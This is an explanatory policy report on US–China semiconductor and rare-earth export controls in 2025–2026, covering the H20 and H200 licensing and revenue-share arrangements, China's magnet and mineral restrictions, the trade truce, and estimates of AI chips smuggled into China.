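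Partner governments objected to the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission said that all members should be able to buy American chips without limits, and Poland, a NATO ally, protested its place in the middle group. BIS had said that it based the ranking on each country's safeguards against diversion and its AI industry, but the ranking gave close allies the same default cap as countries with much weaker ties to Washington.

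BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Whether any numerical limit can hold

Between 2022 and 2024, Nvidia twice redesigned its chips to fit new limits. This was legal, and BIS should have expected it, since a company can see from a published limit exactly how fast a product it may sell. The effectiveness of such a limit depends on how useful the best permitted product is. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 kept only 15% of the H100's. The second formula was therefore far more effective than the first at limiting arithmetic speed. Nvidia made up some of the loss with memory, which BIS had not measured.

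BIS could add memory bandwidth to the formula, and in January 2025 it began to take bandwidth into account. When exporters gave notice of a 3A090.b chip for China, officials would check whether its bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second and whether it was going into a computing cluster. The H20 had four times that bandwidth, but exporters did not have to notify BIS about it. The Diffusion Rule's caps did not count H20s either, so a country in the middle group could have bought any number of them.

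The limit on separately sold HBM was harder to design around, because BIS set it below the performance of every product on the market. A manufacturer could comply only by selling memory too slow to be much use in an advanced AI chip. A similar limit on processors would restrict many gaming cards and other ordinary products, which BIS had deliberately avoided restricting.

Officials can also keep the power to refuse a chip that meets every published limit. Nvidia would then have less reason to design chips to meet the limits and more reason to lobby the officials. It would also have to develop products without knowing whether it could sell them.

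## Chip licences, rare earths and the trade truce, 2025–2026

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below every published limit. The order also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025). Officials said they worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 they said the requirement would last indefinitely.

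Nvidia had few customers for the H20 outside China, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, as NVIDIA (2025) reported in May. That quarter, it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the order and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth afterwards. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter, or 15% of its revenue without the order.

The official reason for restricting the H20 was that it could be used in supercomputers, which left little room for bargaining because no Chinese concession would change that. But by July the administration was ready to license the chip again, and export controls had become part of the trade talks.

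### Magnets for software

Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025. China responded in part by requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles keep their strength when hot. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China issued licences slowly, and within weeks some car plants in the United States and Europe had stopped for lack of magnets.

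On May 13 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS gave much the same reasons as the rule's corporate and foreign critics and promised a replacement. The decision mostly helped Nvidia and the countries in the rule's middle group, because the older restrictions on China stayed in place. On the same day BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US law.

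Later in May, BIS told chip design software makers that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The swap was fairly direct and took about five weeks. The Financial Times reported that BIS also held back other controls on China during the tariff talks.

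### The 15% payment

In July the administration also said it would approve H20 sales, a decision Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the deal on magnets. According to the Tax Policy Center, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang agreed with Trump on August 6 to pay the government 15% of the proceeds, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put the government's share of quarterly sales on that scale at $1.1 billion.

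The payment did nothing to keep H20s out of supercomputers. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained that it showed that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

The payment was also legally doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The Constitution bars taxes on goods exported from any state and reserves the power to tax for Congress. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the payment violated the ban on fees and usurped Congress's power, and may also have violated the ban on export taxes. Courts consider whether a charge reflects the cost of a government service, and this payment rose with the value of the sales.

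The government had one good reply on export taxes. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ship it to China without exporting it from an American state, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the constitutional ban covers such sales. But this argument does not help with the ban on licence fees, which applies wherever the goods are shipped from.

The administration never made clear how the payment would work. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not mention it, and Tom's Hardware reported that the White House said its legality was still "being ironed out". In late August Nvidia's finance chief said that the government expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had warned investors that such a request might lead to lawsuits and help competitors who did not have to pay. Nvidia had little reason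 to sue, since it wanted the licences, but Dong thinks that competitors, cloud companies and American chip buyers could. For the H200, the administration later collected its share as an import duty.

### Beijing's warnings to buyers

Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025). China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over supposed security risks in the H20. In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, and in September they effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China.

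China's antitrust regulator then announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of its 2020 approval to buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Those terms require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. Nvidia could therefore have to break either those terms or an American export rule.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing may have used the security complaints to press for better chips and details of Nvidia's technology. China also reportedly wanted the United States to relax its controls on HBM. Looser controls would have been worth more to Beijing than H20s, because Huawei could put the memory in its own processors. Rejecting the H20 also left more orders for Chinese chip designers, so Beijing had a reason to do it even if Washington offered nothing better.

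### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS closed the subsidiary gap in the Entity List with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that ownership could be direct or indirect, and that the stakes of several listed owners were added together. The rule also covered companies owned by organisations on BIS's list of military users or by some people under US sanctions.

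Suppose a listed Chinese chipmaker owns all of a holding company, which owns 30% of a packaging firm in Malaysia. A listed Chinese toolmaker owns another 20%. Together they own 50%, so an American supplier needs a licence to sell the firm anything that would require a licence for sale to its listed owners. If the toolmaker cut its stake to 19%, the firm would no longer be covered.

An exporter has to gather this ownership information from company registers in several countries, some of which publish little of it. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) later advised companies to use the suspension to fill gaps in what they knew about their customers' owners (*BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*).

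The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of cheap, simple car chips owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024. On September 30, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended him. The government denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that US officials had raised the chief executive's position with the Dutch government months earlier.

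On October 4 Beijing barred exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Honda soon had to cut production in North America. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers need months to test and approve a replacement, so a shortage of a part costing a few cents could stop an assembly line. China allowed civilian exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia's European and Chinese halves kept fighting over control of the company and supplies of wafers.

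### China's reach over foreign-made goods

On October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced much broader rare-earth controls. They added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the controlled list, along with some processing equipment and technology. Several of these elements are used in lasers, including military rangefinders, and erbium amplifies signals in the optical fibres that connect data centres. In April, China had already restricted yttrium, which toolmakers use to protect the insides of etching machines. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the October package also covered battery technology and some industrial diamonds.

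The most important change was that foreign companies could need China's permission to sell to each other. Two of the tests closely resembled American ones:

- **Content.** A magnet made abroad needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For a $10 magnet, that is one cent. The American de minimis limit for most goods bound for China is 25%, or $2.50.
- **Process.** A magnet made abroad with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology needed a licence even if the ore came from Australia. This works like the foreign direct product rule.

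Beijing also said it would review case by case any applications for materials to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or memory chips with 256 layers or more. It would generally refuse foreign military users and companies at least half owned by organisations on its own lists. Applicants would have had to tell Chinese officials a good deal about the supply chains of TSMC, Samsung and the companies that equip them.

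It is hard to know how well this would have worked, because Beijing suspended the package before the two tests were due to take effect on December 1. A Japanese magnet maker that depends on Chinese material would probably have obeyed, since Beijing could stop its supplies, but a company that already had another source would have had less to fear.

China had tried narrower controls before. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium, used in radar and power chips, and germanium, used in night-vision lenses and optical fibre. On December 3, 2024, the day after the United States restricted HBM, China banned sales to American buyers of both metals, antimony, and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. American buyers still got antimony through Thailand and Mexico. A rule that covers sales between foreign countries would make such indirect sales riskier.

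### The truce and its extensions

Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff after the October announcement. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. ArentFox Schiff noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American concession in a television interview before BIS had published anything. The Affiliates Rule would return automatically unless BIS extended the suspension.

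Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in May, September and November. Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months. Bessent had discussed a "bigger deal" with Vice Premier He Lifeng but did not promise one by the new deadline, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). On November 9 both sides put the extension into effect, and BIS and China's commerce ministry each set January 10, 2027 as the new deadline.

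At the November meeting in Shenzhen, the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations. China's account did not mention rare earths or chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Analysts expected another extension when the leaders met at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

| Measure | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
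|---|---|---|
| US controls on AI chips, HBM and chipmaking equipment | 2022–2024 | In force, with licences for some chips |
| US licences for chip design software for China | May 2025 | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
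| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Both governments kept the controls they cared about most. Chinese companies still cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, and American companies still need China's permission to buy dysprosium. Even when China suspended its gallium ban, it kept its restrictions on the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

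### Can each side deter the other?

The United States and China can each quickly damage the other's industry. Since April 2025, both have retreated from export controls after the other retaliated, but the threat of retaliation did not deter them from imposing those controls. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September despite Beijing's hold on magnets, only months after the magnet shortage. China announced its October controls knowing that Trump could raise tariffs.

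Deterrence may have worked better after that, though it is hard to observe because success means that rules are not issued. The best evidence is that BIS has kept the Affiliates Rule suspended, despite the gap this leaves in the Entity List, and reportedly held back other measures during the 2025 talks.

A new American rule on AI chips took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had vowed to retaliate against such curbs, but five days after the rule took effect it extended the suspension of its gallium ban, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. The threat did not stop the rule, and Beijing did not immediately use one of its most obvious means of retaliation. China's threats probably carry more weight against broader measures like the Affiliates Rule, which would have disrupted ordinary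 trade with a very large number of companies, than against the November rule, which mostly closed ways around existing controls.

Critics in Washington object to any bargaining over security controls. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer said that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Former officials agreed with Schumer that earlier administrations had refused to discuss such controls in trade talks. The critics' worry is reasonable, because a government that gets concessions by withholding magnets will want to do it again. But refusing to negotiate did not prevent retaliation. While the Biden administration was keeping chip controls out of trade talks, China restricted gallium and germanium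 exports in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024.

Congress could take the choice away from the president by writing controls into law, and senators from both parties have proposed several bills to do so. China would then gain less by pressing the White House. The White House would also have less to offer if China cut off magnets over another issue, such as tariffs.

### How fast each side could replace what it lacks

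A cut in magnet supplies hurts much sooner than a cut in chip supplies. A car plant may have only a few weeks' stock of magnets, while a data centre can keep using its chips for years after the last delivery. China therefore has the stronger position in a dispute that lasts six months.

In the long run, rare earths are easier to replace than the most advanced chipmaking equipment. The ores are fairly common, and engineers outside China know how to refine them. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, so a government could afford to pay several times the market price. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave similar support to MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. It bought a stake in the company, guaranteed a minimum price and backed a new magnet plant due to open in 2028. Lynas, an Australian company, began separating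 dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025.

Japan's experience suggests that replacement will take longer than the plans imply. After China cut off rare earth exports to Japan for about two months in 2010, Japan financed Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned products to use less of the materials. More than a decade later, it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. Low prices bankrupted Molycorp, a previous owner of the American mine, in 2015. Dysprosium and terbium are the hardest to replace, because few deposits outside China and Myanmar contain much of them.

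China has replaced some of what it lacks faster than that. TrendForce expected Chinese companies to supply 50% of the country's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. Market share can overstate progress, though, because it rises when Beijing discourages purchases from Nvidia, even if Chinese companies end up with less computing power. Replacing HBM will probably take years, and replacing EUV machines more than a decade.

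The United States can therefore expect to reduce its dependence on Chinese magnets before China reduces its dependence on foreign lithography, provided that governments keep funding mines and refineries after the shortage ends. This gives Washington a reason to prolong the truce while the new plants are built. China's best response is to export enough rare earths to preserve the truce but too few for its customers to build large stocks. Its shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

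## Permission to sell the H200 to China, December 2025 to autumn 2026

On December 8, 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan truce, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The US government would get 25% of the proceeds, and AMD and Intel could expect similar terms. The permission did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or Rubin, the generation after them. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and until then BIS had reviewed license applications to sell either chip to China with a presumption of denial.

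This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. An H200 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic as an H20, and its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit of 4,800. BIS put the new policy into its regulations on January 15, 2026. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

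### Which chips qualify

The 2023 formula gives this result for the H200 at 8 bits:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

| Chip | 8-bit speed, trillions of operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

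AMD's chip is only 80 points below the TPP limit, or 0.4%, so BIS almost certainly chose the number to let it through.

The B200 consists of two dies. A chip with only one of them would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000, both below the limits. Nvidia had twice before designed chips to fit a BIS formula, but this time BIS made doing so harder. According to its summary of the rule, the new policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States. The rule also ties sales in China to sales in the United States.

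That link makes the policy nearly useless for the H20, which sold mainly in China, but BIS had already licensed that chip separately.

### The conditions

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, might therefore get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but probably not for one in Malaysia. The difference is odd if the main worry is misuse, since American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian site more easily.

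Under the volume cap, the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. Suppose Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale in 2024. It may then send up to 400,000 to China and Macau, and if it has already sent 300,000, the next licence can cover no more than 100,000. Each product has its own cap, so AMD's sales of the MI325X do not use up any of Nvidia's allowance.

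The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The second condition is hard to promise during a shortage, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, though it is easier for chips that Nvidia has already built.

Other conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the security of the site, and name any remote users from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not, without BIS's permission, pass model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read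 literally, this condition would require it to get BIS's permission before publishing a model trained on licensed H200s.

Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment there. It checks the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. The test can confirm that a shipment of H200s does not contain anything faster, but it cannot show who uses the chips afterwards. To know that, BIS depends heavily on the buyer's screening of its customers.

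### How the tariff applies

On January 14 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain imported AI chips. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives two narrow bands of performance:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Chip in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | MI325X |

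The H100 is outside both bands because its memory is too slow, so it could qualify for the easier review without the tariff. Importers do not pay the tariff on chips for American data centres, research, startups or several other domestic uses.

A US tariff would not normally apply to a chip made in Taiwan and sold to China. It applies here because BIS's conditions bring the chip through the United States:

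1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia imports it into the United States and pays 25% of its value to customs.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the shipment to China under a BIS licence.

Nvidia could avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, but BIS would then presume denial.

An import tariff is easier to defend in court than the 15% payment on the H20, because it is not formally an export tax or a licence fee. A challenger could still argue that the tariff amounts to an export tax, since the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires it.

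### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent months lobbying for the sales. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The case for selling is based on claims about China's dependence on American technology, Nvidia's revenue and the age of the chips.

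Supporters expect Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips to keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei would then lose sales and the customers it needs to improve its chips. The United States would also keep some leverage, because it could threaten to cut off a product that Chinese companies rely on.

Critics reply that Beijing will let companies buy American chips only until Chinese ones are good enough, and will then order or pay them to switch. In the meantime the H200s would help Chinese companies train better models.

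Much of this disagreement depends on whether Chinese chipmakers have spare capacity. If they do, each H200 sold in China may replace a Huawei sale and slow Huawei's progress. If they already sell every chip they can make, H200s mostly add to China's total computing power. The second case seems closer to the truth during a shortage, though large American sales could still discourage Chinese companies from investing in domestic chips for later years.

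The argument that Nvidia needs sales to China to pay for research was stronger in 2025 than it is now. When the US government restricted the H20, Nvidia expected to lose about 15% of its next quarter's revenue. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, nearly 12 times its licensed sales to China, so it did not need those sales to pay for research.

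Sales could have been larger if both governments had allowed them. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, 600,000 H200s would bring in $15 billion, or 13% of one quarter of Nvidia's revenue. But supporters of the sales would have to show that Nvidia would spend the money on research that it could not otherwise afford.

Supporters also point out that American companies have better chips than the H200. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin systems by November 2026, which put the H200 two generations behind. Critics answer that a buyer can make up for older chips by using more of them. On TPP, about 2.3 H200s match one B200:

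36,000 / 15,832 ≈ 2.3

An H200 uses 700 watts and a B200 uses 1,000, but the H200 is so much slower that it would need about 60% more electricity to do the same arithmetic. A large Chinese company could probably afford that. The difference is greater in some inference work, because the B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed, while the H200 has no 4-bit mode. TPP doesn't reflect this advantage because it multiplies speed by bit length. Using more chips also requires more cables and switches, and the chips spend more time exchanging data.

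Using chips a generation behind therefore makes computing more expensive but does not firmly limit it. The number of chips matters more. If ten Chinese companies each bought 100,000 H200s, together they would have as much computing power, measured by TPP, as 440,000 B200s. That is about 20 times the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given most countries for 2025–2027.

Congress was mostly unconvinced. At a House hearing on January 14, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged lawmakers to "reverse the policy", as Mayer Brown reports. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had already introduced a bill that would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license exports of advanced AI chips to China. Another bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China.

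### Few deliveries

Beijing limited purchases from the start. In January Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. By May BIS had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but none had received any chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

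On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). BIS had meanwhile approved more buyers, including a unit of ZTE, the company it had cut off from American suppliers in 2018.

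The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their US licences allowed up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside mainland China, and told companies they could send chips to Hong Kong.

China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s at the time, most of them built for Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware also noted that Hong Kong could not supply enough electricity to run most of the licensed chips. At 700 watts each, 500,000 H200s would draw 350 megawatts, not counting cooling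 or the rest of the servers.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries. Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference.

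Nvidia's sales seem too low to account for 600,000 chips. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter would cover only about 96,000 H200s at $25,000 each, and Kessler had called earlier shipments trivial. Nvidia or its partners may still have owned most of the chips, or the estimate may be too high. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so all 600,000 chips would fit under the cap only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s. BIS keeps the licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot check this.

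On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had not included any in its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's limits could explain it on their own, but Huang had resigned the week before and Nvidia's China business was under heavy scrutiny in Washington, which may also have contributed.

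### Did the sales preserve dependence?

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slower but comply with US export rules. The cards' list prices totalled over $35 billion. These orders suggest that many developers would stay with Nvidia if they could choose freely.

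The main weakness in the dependence argument is that Chinese companies could not choose freely. Washington had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy ten times as many H200s as Beijing initially let into the mainland. Beijing also allowed the chips for training, where Chinese substitutes were weakest, while trying to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. Critics would expect roughly this behavior from a government that buys foreign chips only until it can replace them.

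Beijing's limits also lend some support to the argument for selling. Chinese officials had little reason to keep out useful chips during a shortage unless they thought unrestricted imports would take customers from Huawei and other domestic companies. As with the H20, they may also have been holding out for a better offer. James (2026) judged in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that the deliveries had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. That judgment looks too strong given the later orders for graphics cards, at least for companies that could still buy American products.

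The effects of large, steady sales are still unknown. Such sales might have slowed China's chipmakers, or simply given Chinese AI companies more computing power without changing Beijing's plans. The low deliveries were also a weak test of BIS's safeguards, since a few tens of thousands of chips at well-known companies are much easier to track than a million.

The chips that arrived still matter. At half its peak 8-bit speed, which is optimistic, an H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them could train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, in about 20 weeks, and 100,000 could do it in about two weeks. Washington can refuse the next licence if Beijing drops Nvidia, but the buyers will keep the chips they already have and any models trained on them.

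## Smuggling, rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also get American computing power without a licence. Smugglers brought restricted chips into China. Other chips went to false end users, meaning companies abroad that promised the seller they would keep the chips and then passed them on, or that hid their true owners or controllers. And Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centres, which was usually legal until November 2026.

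Suppose 1,000 H200s in a Malaysian data centre train models for an internet company in Beijing. If a Malaysian firm owned the chips and rented them out, nobody broke American law before the November rule. If the owner was secretly a subsidiary of the Beijing company, the seller needed a licence and somebody lied to avoid it. If the owner shipped the servers on to Beijing, that was smuggling. The Beijing company gets much the same computing power in all three cases, but customs officers have a chance of catching the servers only in the third, when they cross the border.

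### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all were H100s, that would be nearly three times the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule offered most countries for 2025–2027. The estimate relied heavily on press reports of individual smuggling operations and on evidence from Chinese resellers, and its range is wide because reporters see only part of the trade.

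Court cases give firmer evidence of smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner, who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 6,400 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in connection with $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that at least $510 million worth had gone on to China within a few weeks. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion would buy 50,000. Prosecutions give only a minimum for smuggling, since they cover only what investigators have found and think they can prove.

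Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total far higher in *No Red Flags*. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the chip supply chain, they report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The number of chips depends on what the power figure includes. At 2 kilowatts a chip, counting its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 chips. If the figure counts only the 700 watts that an H200 itself uses, the total would be more than two million.

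For years, SemiAnalysis has counted many more GPUs leaving the countries that build them than it can find in data centres outside China. This comparison is a sensible way to look for a hidden trade, but the gap also includes chips in data centres that the analysts have missed and chips waiting in warehouses. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong in November suggest that warehouses can hold a lot of chips. The 1.5 gigawatts also covers a longer period than the 2024 estimate, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

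### What the trade records show

Most of SemiAnalysis's evidence is private, but Nanos and colleagues also published an argument based on customs statistics that anyone can check. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where it was made. If a Taiwanese factory ships a $400,000 server to Malaysia and someone then sends it to Shenzhen, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The gap between their figures shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other places.

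They were not necessarily smuggled. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence, and that some mismatch between trading partners' records is normal. Licensed H200s would also widen the gap, because the rules require them to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. But the records miss any server that an importer hides or declares as something else.

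Prices are better evidence. The servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000–450,000 on average, about the price of a server with eight advanced GPUs. The average rose sharply in 2026 and passed the American average. Memory prices also rose steeply that year, but not nearly enough to make an ordinary server cost $400,000. However, the average reflects the mix of servers rather than how many there were, so the number could still be small.

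For the number, Nanos and colleagues give a value of at least $11 billion in 2026. This can be compared with their total:

$11 billion / $400,000 = 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips

27,500 servers × 10–14 kilowatts ≈ 275–385 megawatts

The public records for 2026 therefore account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. According to the estimate, re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but most of the supporting detail is available only to paying customers. The trade data make it very likely that AI servers reached China through Southeast Asia on a large scale in 2026. The full 1.5 gigawatts is plausible but much less certain.

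### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The most prominent allegations concern Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. US officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

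Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, having acknowledged an affair with the executive, as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported. He was back in the post when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly helped. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also denied giving the former executive confidential information or believing she was a spy.

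Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors, and possibly to regulators, about diversion. Huang replied that his earlier statements had been honest. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections at which "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

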